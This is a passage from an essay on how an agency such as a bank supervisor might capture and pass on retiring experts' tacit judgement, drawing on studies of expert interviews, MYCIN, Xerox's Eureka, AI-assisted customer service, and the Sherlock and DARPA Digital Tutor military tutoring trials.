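Collins and Thorne then invented a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant can double the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models that the researchers tested recommended switching. The ten people whose answers they analysed all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat.

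This was a small test, and the researchers had discarded four other human answers, including a bare "yes" that agreed with the models. The models are also old now. Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail as soon as people ask a new kind of question. That no longer holds in general, because AI has since solved problems whose answers nobody had written down. They also predicted that models would soon solve the goat puzzle because people would discuss it, so later success on it is hard to interpret.

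Collins and Thorne's point about access to conversation is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how well a model reasons. If supervisors work out what counts as a believable excuse while talking after a meeting with a bank, a model can't learn it from their published reports. An agency could let an AI listen to those conversations. Collins and Thorne think it might learn a good deal, but doubt it would learn everything. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still lacked the general training in physics behind some of their judgements. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) leaves open the possibility that models able to understand speech and recognise objects could acquire something like a human upbringing.

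### Is the knowledge only expensive to write down?

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray offer a more hopeful account in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). They argue that much so-called tacit knowledge could be written down, but that doing so would cost more than it is worth. The retiring examiner may never have explained how she reads a valuation because, for thirty years, anyone who wanted to know could ask her. Her departure makes a written explanation more valuable, and AI that transcribes and organises interviews makes it cheaper to produce.

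Collins would agree about relational knowledge, which he thinks people can state. MacKenzie also accepts that the boundary moves as people systematise skills and build them into machines, but he doubts that buying the machines is enough. By 1991, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had collected the relevant literature and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but it had not produced a bomb. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the programme back.

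The abandoned textbook counts somewhat against the economists' view, since a weapons laboratory had good reason to pay for a good one. Still, one designer's failure doesn't show that a well-funded team would fail too. A more lasting difficulty is that codification never ends. Collins and Thorne argue that an active science keeps producing new relational knowledge even as people write down the old. Banking does the same whenever somebody invents a new way to hide a bad loan. The agency would have to keep paying for codification, and it would need examiners good enough to notice what had changed.

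### Could a language model hold the knowledge instead?

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge themselves, using a definition adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't explicitly stored in it but describes an internal structure that causes its behaviour.

Researchers can look for such a structure by altering the model. Suppose a model correctly completes many different sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is. If it has memorised each sentence separately, altering one memory should change only one answer. If a single mechanism produces all the answers, altering it should change them all without changing the model's answers about other landmarks, such as the Brandenburg Gate.

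Kevin Meng and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2022 and mostly found the second pattern. When they edited a fact in a model, its answers to rephrased questions usually changed too, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. It comes from one early model, and some edits failed to spread or affected other facts. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have found the right mechanism.

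Davies's definition is also narrower than what Polanyi and Collins had in mind. A model could meet the definition by storing facts about tourist attractions, without taking part in any community's practice. Even so, Budding's argument makes it more plausible that a model trained on thousands of old loan reviews could absorb patterns that the examiners had never stated. The knowledge would then outlast the examiners, but people could identify it in the model only with specialised tools, and the agency would still have to teach it to its staff.

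### Checking work one could not have produced

An agency may not need to recover everything its experts could do, because people can sometimes check work that they couldn't have produced. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes an accountant, called Maya, whose story comes from a real consulting project. She had worked in restaurant accounting for fifteen years when her employer gave her three months to build a revenue analysis system in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote code that she couldn't have written, and she checked the results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed, for example, that a request for particular days had returned figures for the whole fiscal year.

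Maya had fifteen years of experience and a set of records to compare the answers with. The newer examiners have neither comparable experience nor a list of a loan file's faults to check answers against. Her case is therefore better evidence about the veterans than about their junior colleagues. It is also a single success story from consultants, with no measure of how many errors she missed.

Rousse and Scapini argue that evaluating AI output requires judgement that people form through experience, and that experts can explain this judgement only approximately. They draw on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill, in which beginners follow explicit rules and experts in familiar situations act without deliberating. The psychologist Fernand Gobet disputes that model and argues that experts recognise patterns stored in memory and use them to guide a search for the right answer. If Gobet is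 right, an agency might preserve more expertise by collecting cases than by asking experts for rules, since trainees could learn similar patterns from the cases.

Rousse and Scapini propose a new kind of apprenticeship. Trainees would compare AI output with known examples and work out why the AI had failed, while human mentors explained why an answer was or wasn't good enough. A trainee accountant would do only some reconciliations by hand but would see far more cases than in a traditional apprenticeship. They report no trial of this. The apprenticeship also requires experienced mentors, so an agency that waited until its own experts had retired would have to find mentors elsewhere.

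### The judgements that a manual cannot carry

The objection does not hold for much of what the examiners do. An expert can explain, and an agency can record, how to trace a payment to its source, compare a valuation with the surveyor's report and check whether two companies have the same owner. The agency may still lose this knowledge through neglect.

The objection is much stronger where the right answer depends on a standard that a profession keeps revising. Bank examiners apply such a standard when they decide whether a bank's patience with a borrower has become concealment, or whether a manager's explanation deserves another week of work. Auditors do too when they decide whether an error is serious enough to report, as do appeal judges when they decide whether a lower court acted unreasonably. A manual can show how people decided earlier cases, but someone still has to see which one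 the new case resembles and whether the profession would still decide such cases the same way.

Such judgement can still be taught. Every good examiner learned it from people who had no complete description of it either. But an agency with only its files and nobody left to learn from would have to work out part of the standard again through its own mistakes.

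## How expert judgement can be captured and passed on without full description

The proposal's second premise is that an agency can record its experts' judgement before they retire. The record can be incomplete as long as it is good enough for somebody else to learn from. Researchers have tried interviewing experts, turning their answers into software, collecting the stories they tell each other and, more recently, having AI study their past work.

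### Interviewing experts about hard cases

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for finding out how experts make decisions. An analyst at the invented bank supervisor might ask a retiring examiner to choose a file she nearly misjudged, such as the property developer's, and describe how she reviewed it. The analyst would then go through the review with her again, stopping wherever she could have acted differently to ask what she noticed, what she had expected and what a new examiner would have missed. Perhaps she looked into the developer's payments because they arrived on the same day every month, although the developer sold flats only occasionally. After interviewing several examiners, the analyst would compare their accounts and turn the cues and decisions into a decision tree, a list of rules or a set of training cases.

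Cognitive task analysis interviews help because an expert who can't state a general rule can often remember what she did in a particular case. According to *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022), health researchers use the method to document how expert clinicians decide, since less experienced clinicians can struggle with complex cases or apply a guideline where it doesn't fit. Courses based on these interviews have generally taught people more than courses developed using other methods, although few studies have compared them.

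The interviews still miss whatever the expert can't put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) add in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that the analysis takes so much work that organisations can cover only a small part of what their experts know, and that the results may be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Experts also tend to remember dramatic cases, so the examiner is unlikely to bring up the hundreds of odd-looking files that she rightly left alone. Knowing that the developer's loan was bad may also change how she remembers her first suspicion.

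Trainers can use the interviews without reducing them to rules. In one kind of exercise that military trainers have tried, trainees read a case that stops at each decision, rank the options and give their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. Trainees who come to match the panel have learned to agree with experts about a case that somebody else has laid out, but an examiner also has to find the important facts in a file where nobody has marked them.

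### What MYCIN's rules left out

Expert systems of the 1980s turned what experts said in interviews into software. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) describe them as collections of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Some recommended loans, but the systems had limited commercial success.

One of the best-known expert systems, MYCIN, came from Stanford in the 1970s and advised doctors on infections such as meningitis. It solved problems well enough that the computer scientist William Clancey built a second program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from its rules. Clancey explained in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) that the rules lacked much of what the students needed.

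For example, one MYCIN rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN didn't record the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A student who knew only the rule couldn't tell when a doctor might be right to break it, perhaps because an infection threatened the child's life.

The rules also hid the doctors' strategy. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, so a student who asked why it checked for alcoholism before steroids might be looking for a medical reason that didn't exist. Elsewhere the order reflected a doctor's plan, such as establishing that the patient had meningitis before asking whether bacteria had caused it. GUIDON couldn't explain that plan because nobody had recorded it.

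Even the conditions within a rule were hard to interpret. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was there only because of the assumption that children were not alcoholics, but nothing marked it as less important than the alcoholism condition.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Clancey's explanation was that experts don't need to go through the intermediate steps, because these are the same in every case. But good questions could recover some of the reasoning. One MYCIN rule gave five ranges for the protein in a patient's spinal fluid, each with its own numerical weights for different types of infection. An expert summarized the rule by saying that a low value suggested a virus and a high one suggested bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis, then explained that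 infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production.

The researchers then rebuilt the system for teaching. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe a version that stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts and covered competing diagnoses, so that students could learn when to suspect a particular infection. Clancey later recalled that he had labelled his printout of the original rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think it would have been more accurate to describe them as representations of what three doctors knew.

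A bank supervisor's checklist could easily have the same gaps. "Trace the interest payments of property developers" is a usable instruction, but a new examiner also needs to know that banks sometimes hide a bad loan by lending the borrower the interest. Otherwise she may not think to check a shipping company whose bank is doing the same thing. MYCIN's developers could go back to the doctors when they found something missing, but an agency that discovers the gaps after its examiners have retired may have nobody to ask.

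### Stories and tips among Xerox technicians

Xerox's manuals for repairing office copiers also gave technicians a series of tests and replacements to carry out, without explaining what the tests were for. The anthropologist Julian Orr studied these technicians in the mid-1980s, and Brand retells the story in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. Xerox had adopted this style of manual when it planned to hire less experienced people, after the supply of technicians trained by the military ran out.

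The technicians learned about difficult faults mainly from "war stories", which they told each other over meals. In one, a senior technician described an improved circuit board that no longer burned out when a certain part short-circuited. Instead, the machine crashed and displayed an error code, and the manual's advice for that code didn't mention the faulty part. He and a colleague took four hours to solve the problem, which they did by running the machine until it also displayed a second code that led them to the right part.

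The manual didn't cover this fault because the new board had created it. Anyone who heard the story would know what to do next time, and might also learn to keep a machine failing until a better clue appeared. The stories were short because the listeners already knew the machines. Orr noticed that storytellers added detail when somebody looked confused, which someone writing a record can't do.

Xerox's researchers first tried to help the company's technicians with an expert system. Technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but not much use, because it covered only common faults that they could already fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips written by the technicians themselves. Each tip gave a problem, its cause and its solution, along with the author's name, and expert technicians checked it before it went to everyone else. The French technicians who helped design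 Eureka turned down an offer of payment for tips because they thought payment would encourage quantity over quality.

In an early French trial, 40 technicians used Eureka for two months while 40 similar technicians worked without it. Those with Eureka spent about 10% less on parts and about 10% less time on repairs. Whalen and Bobrow, who worked on the project, estimate in *Communal knowledge sharing* (2011) that Eureka saved Xerox more than $100 million over a dozen years.

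These results come from trained technicians who could look up the tips as they worked, so they are weak evidence that a novice could learn the trade from the database. One tip was to load a certain paper with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught", which is most useful to someone who has had the training. The invented supervisor's veterans could probably use a similar collection well, but its newer examiners would need more explanation.

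Xerox's managers also insisted that technicians follow the manual, which made it risky to admit what good work involved. One technician therefore kept a clean copy for the quality inspectors and a separate "cheat sheet" for doing the job well. Examiners who expect trouble for departing from official procedure may likewise leave their best methods out of the agency's records.

### Learning from the best performers' work

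In the customer service study that Brookings cited, an AI passed on some expertise without anyone having to explain it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat. The AI's developers trained it on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. The AI suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

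With the AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more, a little below the 34% that Brookings quoted. Agents with two months' experience who had the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

Technical failures sometimes shut the AI down for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, which showed how agents performed without it. During these outages, they finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they first received the AI. Those who had used it for only a month were not much faster, but those who had used it for three months were. Agents who had followed many of its suggestions from the start improved, while those who had often ignored them did not.

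We would expect that pattern if agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded. But during outages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Outages were also rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems at those times. Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter when the AI was working, and the estimated time savings during outages were even larger. Learning alone can't easily explain why agents would do better without the tool, so the exact size of the effect is unreliable.

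*Generative AI at Work* is therefore encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn expertise nobody has put into words. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, also found that AI suggestions raised customer ratings most for the lowest-rated agents. It found little change in its objective measure of service quality, and it did not study long-run learning or deskilling.

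Loan review is harder to learn this way. A support chat takes about 40 minutes, and the customer's replies quickly show the agent whether a suggestion has worked. Examiners may wait years for that kind of feedback. This delay would also make it hard for developers training an AI on examiners' work to tell which examiners were the top performers.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

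The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human instruction, so it may use concepts that no human expert has described. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to extract new concepts from the program and tests whether people can learn them. Four top grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

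The experiment suggests that well-chosen examples could help an agency teach its staff expertise that is stored in a model. However, it involved only four people, who already knew a great deal about chess, and it tested them on positions that illustrated the concepts rather than on whole games. A new examiner has much less knowledge to connect an unfamiliar pattern to. Examiners also have no equivalent of a strong chess program to check whether a proposed answer about a credit file is good.

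### Language models as interviewers and analysts

An agency could have a language model conduct the interviews. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an interviewer to document a table of company data, starting with only the table's name and column headings. After each answer, it updated and scored its description, listed what was missing and decided whether to keep asking the same employee or move on to another. It recovered everything about the table in 94.9% of 864 runs, sometimes without speaking to the only specialist.

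But the employees in these runs were also language models, and they knew only facts they could state. Real employees forget, misunderstand questions and get tired of answering them. The experiment is better evidence that software can find scattered facts, such as one bank's odd way of dating valuations, than that it can draw out judgement.

Cho and colleagues had a model study what experts did instead of asking them about it. They used written exchanges in which a child makes a maths mistake and a tutor replies, with one reply from a novice and one from an expert for each mistake. They gave 320 of these exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to write a guide to how expert teachers think. They compared this guide with a three-step one that earlier researchers had developed through cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors.

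The main experiment involved 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each saw one of several guides or none, then replied to five mistakes. On a ten-point scale, people without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. Those with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 points below, and those with the model's guide scored about the same as the experts.

Most of the model's advantage over the interviews came from a more caring tone. Its guide's advice was to acknowledge the child's effort first, and about 60% of the replies from people using it opened with something like "Good try". The two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness, which measured how well a reply helped the child find and correct the mistake. Usefulness is closer than tone to what an examiner needs.

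The results also don't show that the experts couldn't explain the importance of encouragement. The interview-based guide included it, but only as one option in a long list of strategies, so the analysts may have understated what the experts told them. Cho and colleagues found a similar problem with the model's own guide, which led to worse replies when the model had to fit it into three steps.

A language model also scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample and broadly agreed with its scores, though less closely on usefulness than on caring. In a separate test, where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, guides based on only one to three exchanges gave unstable results, and guides made with a weaker model did not help. General tutoring tips from a college website worked about as well overall as the guide drawn from experts' replies, but the experts' guide did better on usefulness,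 so the model had learned at least something specific to teaching maths.

AI can also turn existing documents into a course, but the evidence for this is weaker. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026), in *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, used it to produce about 3,000 pages of material on AI agents. They checked a sample of 20 examples themselves and found 95% accuracy, but only five of ten chapters met their standard for how the teaching should progress. Three people studied the material and passed a professional exam, but there was no comparison group. Even one error in twenty would be a problem for new examiners, who can't yet tell which item is wrong.

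### What the bank supervisor should keep

Nobody appears to have published a trial of these methods with bank examiners. But results from other fields make it likely that an agency could preserve enough to help people learn, as long as it keeps more than its rules and final reports.

Old credit files are the obvious place to start, because trainees can practise on them. The files are more useful if the agency also records what happened to each loan. But even a well-judged loan can fail in a recession, so an experienced examiner would need to confirm what a good review should have found. The collection should include plenty of sound loans, or trainees will learn to find fault with every loan.

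Overruled findings may be even more valuable. When a senior examiner struck out a junior's finding or added one the junior had missed, the agency gained two readings of the same file, much like the paired replies in the maths experiment. A language model could look for the most common corrections, and trainees could try to predict them. This works only if the agency kept both the junior's draft and the final report.

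A file that an examiner approved won't show what briefly worried her or why she dismissed the concern. Interviewers can bring the file and ask her about this, and the agency can record experts while they teach, as the developers of a US Navy tutoring system did with human tutors. For knowledge that changes quickly, such as how a particular bank presents its valuations, short signed tips like Eureka's would be easier to update than a manual.

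The best records date from before the examiners began editing AI drafts. Later findings mostly reflect what the AI flagged, so people or models that learned from them would also learn to overlook circular payments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a related concern in customer service, where the best agents came to rely more on the AI's suggestions and may leave fewer original solutions for future versions to learn from. The invented supervisor's useful files are at least eight years old and contain nothing about newer ways to hide a bad loan.

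The agency also needs its experts to test what it has recorded. It could give a new examiner the recorded material and ten unfamiliar files, switch off the AI, and ask a retiring expert to review the faults she missed. Each missed fault would point to something the record lacks or explains badly, and the expert would still be there to fix it.

The invented supervisor has left this late, but it could pay some of its retired examiners to be interviewed. Its remaining veterans should probably practise on old files until their skill returns before anyone records how they work.

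## Two military tutoring systems that compressed years of experience

Once an agency has recorded what its experts know, it still has to teach that knowledge to others. The proposal's third premise is that a tutor can pass on expert judgement faster than experience does. The strongest evidence for this comes from two American military projects that taught technicians to find faults in equipment: Sherlock, which the Air Force tested in the late 1980s, and the Digital Tutor, which a defence research agency developed for the Navy around 2010. Both predate language models, so specialists had to build the lessons by hand.

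### Why the Air Force wanted Sherlock

When an electronic unit on an F-15 fighter seems faulty, mechanics remove it and send it to a repair shop. Technicians there connect it to a test station, a large machine that sends the unit the signals it would receive in the aircraft and measures its response. If a test fails, the fault may be in the unit, the connections or the test station itself, and technicians can see very little of what the station is doing.

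The Air Force had tried to make this work less demanding by giving technicians step-by-step procedures and machines that diagnosed their own faults. But Parker explains in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* that designers could not foresee every fault or combination of faults, so people still had to take over when the procedures and diagnostics failed. Technicians who relied on these aids got "a false sense of security" and did not develop the expertise they would then need. The invented bank supervisor's newer examiners are in much the same position with their AI drafts.

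Ordinary work in the shops did little to build that expertise either. The shops' priority was to keep aircraft flying, so the most experienced technicians usually took the difficult faults and trainees got little practice with them. Test stations also broke down rarely and at random, so nobody could arrange for trainees to meet the easier faults first.

Sherlock simulated the shop on a computer. It presented 34 troubleshooting scenarios in a fixed order that researchers based on studies of how experts work and where beginners struggle. In most scenarios, the manual's recommended repair didn't fix the fault, as often happens in real shops. The trainee then had to work out which parts of the circuit had been active during the failed test and choose what to measure or replace next.

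Trainees who got stuck could ask for hints at up to five levels. The least explicit summarised what they had done so far, and the most explicit explained how to carry out the next step. Sherlock sometimes intervened without being asked, for example when a trainee forgot to switch off a dangerous voltage.

Much of the time saving probably came from the choice of cases. Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, points out that the simulation could shorten the routine steps that take up much of a real repair, leaving more time for difficult decisions.

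### What technicians learned from Sherlock

Parker describes a trial with 32 technicians at two F-15 bases. Researchers ranked them by troubleshooting skill, paired people with similar scores and randomly assigned one of each pair to Sherlock. Those 16 technicians used it for an average of 20 hours over about three weeks, while the others continued their usual on-the-job training. In the main test, technicians explained aloud how they would track down a fault, without Sherlock's hints. The testers did not know who had used Sherlock.

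The two groups had started with similar scores, 56 for the Sherlock group and 53 for the others. Afterwards the Sherlock group led by about 20 points. Its average score was close to that of skilled technicians with 114 months' experience, although its members averaged only 28 months. The researchers tested both groups again five to six months later, and the Sherlock group still led by about 15 points. This later test is better evidence of lasting learning than the combat engineers' same-week tests.

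*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) cites earlier research in which 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job. The trainees already had more than two years in the shop, so this doesn't mean that a beginner could replace four years of work with a few days of exercises. The experienced technicians had also presumably learned a great deal that the test didn't cover. The result is more relevant to people who know a workplace but have seldom handled a hard case alone, which describes the newer bank examiners fairly well.

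The original Sherlock gave every trainee the same problems, whatever their weaknesses. Its successor, Sherlock 2, added a review after each problem. Trainees watched a replay of their own solution and compared it with an expert's, including the expert's reasons for each action. They could easily miss these reasons when watching an expert work, because the expert might never mention them. Trainees also criticised their own work and then checked their criticism against the computer's.

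Gott tested Sherlock 2 at three bases, comparing 18 technicians who used it with 23 who did not. The trial also included 13 master technicians who averaged more than ten years' experience. One test used equipment that was new to the technicians, which the researchers called Frankenstation. The table gives average scores on the oral tests.

| Oral test | Without Sherlock 2 | With Sherlock 2 | Master technicians |
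|---|---|---|---|
| Usual equipment, first problem | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Usual equipment, second problem | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Unfamiliar equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |

The tutored technicians kept most of their lead over the untutored group when the equipment changed. Across the oral and written tests, the effect sizes ranged from 0.76 to 1.27. But the master technicians, who had scored below the tutored group on the usual equipment, scored above it on the unfamiliar equipment. The groups were small, so this reversal may be due to chance, but it is consistent with long experience teaching things that practice on known faults does not.

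Scores also varied much less among the tutored technicians. On the first problem, their standard deviation was 5 points, compared with 37 for the untutored group. Much of the average gain may therefore have come from people who would otherwise have done very badly. The tutored technicians also replaced fewer parts. Gott says technicians tend to replace parts when they have run out of useful ideas.

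The Sherlock 2 trial partly replicates the earlier one, but the same Air Force research programme developed and tested both versions, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Gott reports that Sherlock 2 trainees sometimes asked senior technicians for a second opinion because they found the tutor's advice too narrow or incomplete. An agency that built a tutor to replace its retired experts could not offer trainees that second opinion.

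### How the Digital Tutor captured expert teaching

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military technology research, set a more ambitious goal for the Digital Tutor. DARPA wanted it to turn new recruits into expert information technology technicians in 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for their initial training. These technicians maintain ships' computer networks, and every year they were referring about 5,000 problems they couldn't solve to civilian experts on shore.

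Fletcher and Morrison worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which evaluated the project. They explain that the developers began by observing and interviewing Navy technicians whose colleagues considered them experts. The developers then looked for tutors who knew part of the subject deeply and could teach it one-on-one. Candidates auditioned by tutoring a typical student for half an hour, and the developers chose 24.

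The tutors taught a 16-week course to 15 recruits, almost entirely one to one. Students often studied the same topic with several tutors to hear different approaches. Recruiting the tutors and creating and running the course took about half of the project's funding, before the developers had turned most of the course into software.

The developers recorded the lessons. For each topic, someone, usually a person who had taught it, worked with a software specialist to turn the recordings into computer lessons. They tried each segment on learners and revised it until it worked well enough. The recordings preserved the experts' answers and also showed what a good tutor asked a confused student next. An interview with the same expert might never have revealed those questions.

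Students using the finished Digital Tutor solved problems on the same systems the Navy used at sea, while the software tracked what they did. It asked why something had or had not worked, questioned right answers as well as wrong ones, and made students explain their reasoning. It rarely gave them the correct answer or a direct hint. Everyone spent the same time on each topic, about a week, and faster students received harder problems. The software could not hold a fully open conversation, so it called a human monitor when necessary.

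### How the graduates compared with experienced technicians

The final assessment took place in March and April 2012, soon after the first complete version of the course ended. It compared 12 Digital Tutor graduates with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 Navy technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience. The participants worked in teams of three for two and a half days on problems taken from real requests for help. The only information in one request was that a lieutenant was not receiving email. The cause was a bad route on the mail server, which sent network traffic to the wrong place.

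They also took individual knowledge tests and interviews, and their teams completed a half-day security exercise. The table gives results from Fletcher and Morrison.

| Group | Problems solved, of those attempted | Knowledge test, out of about 350 | Security exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | 104 of 140 (74%) | 272 | 44% |
| Classroom course, 35 weeks | 33 of 87 (38%) | 164 | 45% |
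| Experienced technicians | 52 of 100 (52%) | 132 | 69% |

The tutored teams solved twice as many problems as the experienced teams. Only they attempted any of the five problems classed as very hard, and they solved three. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier draft report on the same assessment, found that the tutored teams left a harmful change in the system after 14% of their attempts, compared with 41% for the experienced teams. This matters in practice because technicians themselves cause about a fifth of the problems that ships report.

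Interviewers also rated the tutored graduates higher than the experienced technicians, though by a smaller margin (2.65 out of 5 against 1.93). In a final exercise, six people from each group worked in two teams to build a computer network. The tutored teams again scored higher overall, but with so few teams the difference was not statistically significant.

Fletcher and Morrison calculated effect sizes of 4.19 for troubleshooting and 3.11 for knowledge, relative to the experienced group. Both are far above the two standard deviations that Bloom reported for human tutoring. But the troubleshooting figure depends heavily on how the evaluators measured the spread of scores.

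To get the effect size of 4.19, the evaluators added up each team's points, which left four totals per group. The tutored teams averaged 132 points and the experienced teams 70. The typical spread between teams in the same group was about 13 points. Dividing the difference of 62 by 13 gives roughly 4.8, and a correction for small samples reduces this to 4.19. In the 2012 draft, the evaluators got only 0.85 for the same exercise because they divided by the spread of scores on individual problems. That spread is much wider in proportion, since even a good team can get five points on one problem and none on the next.

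We can't tell from either calculation how far the average graduate was ahead of the average technician, because people worked in teams. The number of problems solved is easier to interpret. The knowledge test compared individuals, but Fletcher and Morrison accept that it probably put the experienced technicians at a disadvantage, because it covered the whole subject in depth and technicians on large ships often specialise.

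### The Security exercise

In the Security exercise, each team had to find and correct violations in a computer system, such as compromised passwords. The tutored teams lost their advantage. They scored 44%, about the same as the classroom teams, while the experienced teams scored 69%.

Fletcher and Morrison attribute this to the lack of a suitable human tutor. The security expert chosen for the original course had taught for only about two days when his command recalled him. His replacements were capable technicians but less expert in both security and tutoring, and they taught much of the material through lectures. The developers therefore had no expert tutoring in security to copy into the software. The pattern had already appeared in 2009, when students in the original, mostly human-taught course scored 24 points on security, compared with 37 for experienced technicians.

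This is some of the most useful evidence in the project for an agency whose experts are leaving. The same students did very well in subjects that expert tutors had taught, and poorly in security, the one subject that had lost its expert. Unusual ability or well-made software alone should have led to good results in security too.

This doesn't prove that a tutor needs living experts. Fletcher and Morrison did not find the gap between tutored and experienced teams statistically significant, as each group had four teams and the tutored teams' scores varied widely. Losing the expert also changed the teaching method, so the lectures might have caused the problem even if the lecturers had known the subject perfectly. The classroom graduates did just as badly, perhaps because people learn security better on the job than in any course. A proper test would compare two versions of the same lesson,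 one built with an outstanding expert and one with a competent technician.

The task also differed. A technician who gets a request for help already knows that something has gone wrong and has a description of a symptom. In the Security exercise, the teams had to find the violations themselves, which is closer to what a bank examiner does with a loan file. Unfortunately, the tutored teams did worst against experienced people in this exercise.

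If the evaluators' explanation is right, a tutor still depends on the second premise, that an agency can capture its experts' judgement. DARPA's project had to find experts before it could build most of the software. It could look for them in a large civilian computer industry, whereas few people outside bank supervision have spent years examining other people's loans. Once the lessons existed, however, the same experts did not have to teach every new class. The invented supervisor's retired examiners might therefore need to work on a tutor for months rather than return permanently.

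### Other reasons the results may flatter the software

Sailors were not randomly assigned to the three groups in the final assessment. The evaluators took six Digital Tutor graduates from each of two classes of 20, while the classroom group was the first 12 graduates to pass a certification exam. General aptitude scores were similar, though slightly higher for the classroom students, so differences in ability probably don't explain the results.

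It is less clear how good the experienced technicians were. Fletcher and Morrison describe them as especially capable people their ships relied on, but the 2012 draft says the evaluators chose them to be representative. Outperforming the Navy's best technicians after 16 weeks would be much more impressive than outperforming typical ones.

A team's score could also have depended on one outstanding member, but a 2010 assessment in which participants worked alone makes this less worrying. Twenty students who had completed the first seven weeks of the Digital Tutor averaged 26.6 points on 15 troubleshooting problems, while 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7. Many of the classroom graduates scored zero.

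The tests closely matched the Digital Tutor's course. Its developers had studied the problems technicians face at sea, and the evaluators based the troubleshooting test on such problems, while the classroom course spent part of its time preparing students for civilian certificates. Some of the tutored group's advantage may therefore have come from a better choice of what to teach. That still benefits the Navy, but an agency could get some of the same benefit by improving an ordinary course.

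Morrison and Fletcher also report that the Digital Tutor's developer supplied some of the knowledge-test questions, and that the research contractor provided technical support during the exercises. The evaluators and the Navy reviewed the questions for relevance, and Navy experts did the scoring. Even so, the test would have been better without the developer's involvement.

People also did some of the teaching. Students usually spent six hours a day with the software and then two hours in a study hall with a Navy instructor. An outside expert often came to the last study hall of the week to answer especially difficult questions. The results therefore reflect the whole course, and nobody tested how well students would have done with the software alone.

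The software seems to have preserved much of what the original tutors achieved. On the two parts of the knowledge test that both groups took, its graduates averaged 158 points and the human tutors' students averaged 144, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the final assessment came within about a month of graduation, so unlike the first Sherlock trial, it did not measure how much people remembered half a year later.

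### Cost and missing design details

Fletcher and Morrison describe the Digital Tutor as relatively expensive to develop and, at the time, expensive to use, but they expected it to save money. They cite an estimate that classroom training plus the seven years of on-the-job training needed to reach the same standard would cost about 62% more per learner.

That saving depends on having enough learners. About 2,000 sailors a year train for this job. If a tutor cost $20 million to develop (an invented figure), that would be $10,000 per sailor for a single year's intake, but $400,000 per examiner for a bank supervisor with 50 examiners to retrain. Several supervisors could share the cost, but they would need to agree on what good loan review looks like, and any mistake in the tutor would affect all of them.

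An agency also couldn't simply copy the design. In *DARPA Digital Tutor*, a set of public notes on the project, Matuschak complains that the 2014 report has too little detail to build on and that later papers mostly repeat its text. For example, the report explains that the software modelled what each student understood and used this to choose the next task, but not how it chose. Matuschak identifies the likely builder as Acuitus, a California company, and cites a news report that its founder had received more than $50 million from US government agencies. That figure covers the company's government support, not just the Digital Tutor.

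### Later courses and language models

The US government later used the Digital Tutor to prepare military veterans for civilian computer jobs. *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017) reports that 97 of 100 participants finished the 18-week course. Only 4% had military computer training and 8% had studied the subject as civilians. The 86 who looked for work started on salaries averaging $73,000, about what technicians with three to five years' experience typically earned.

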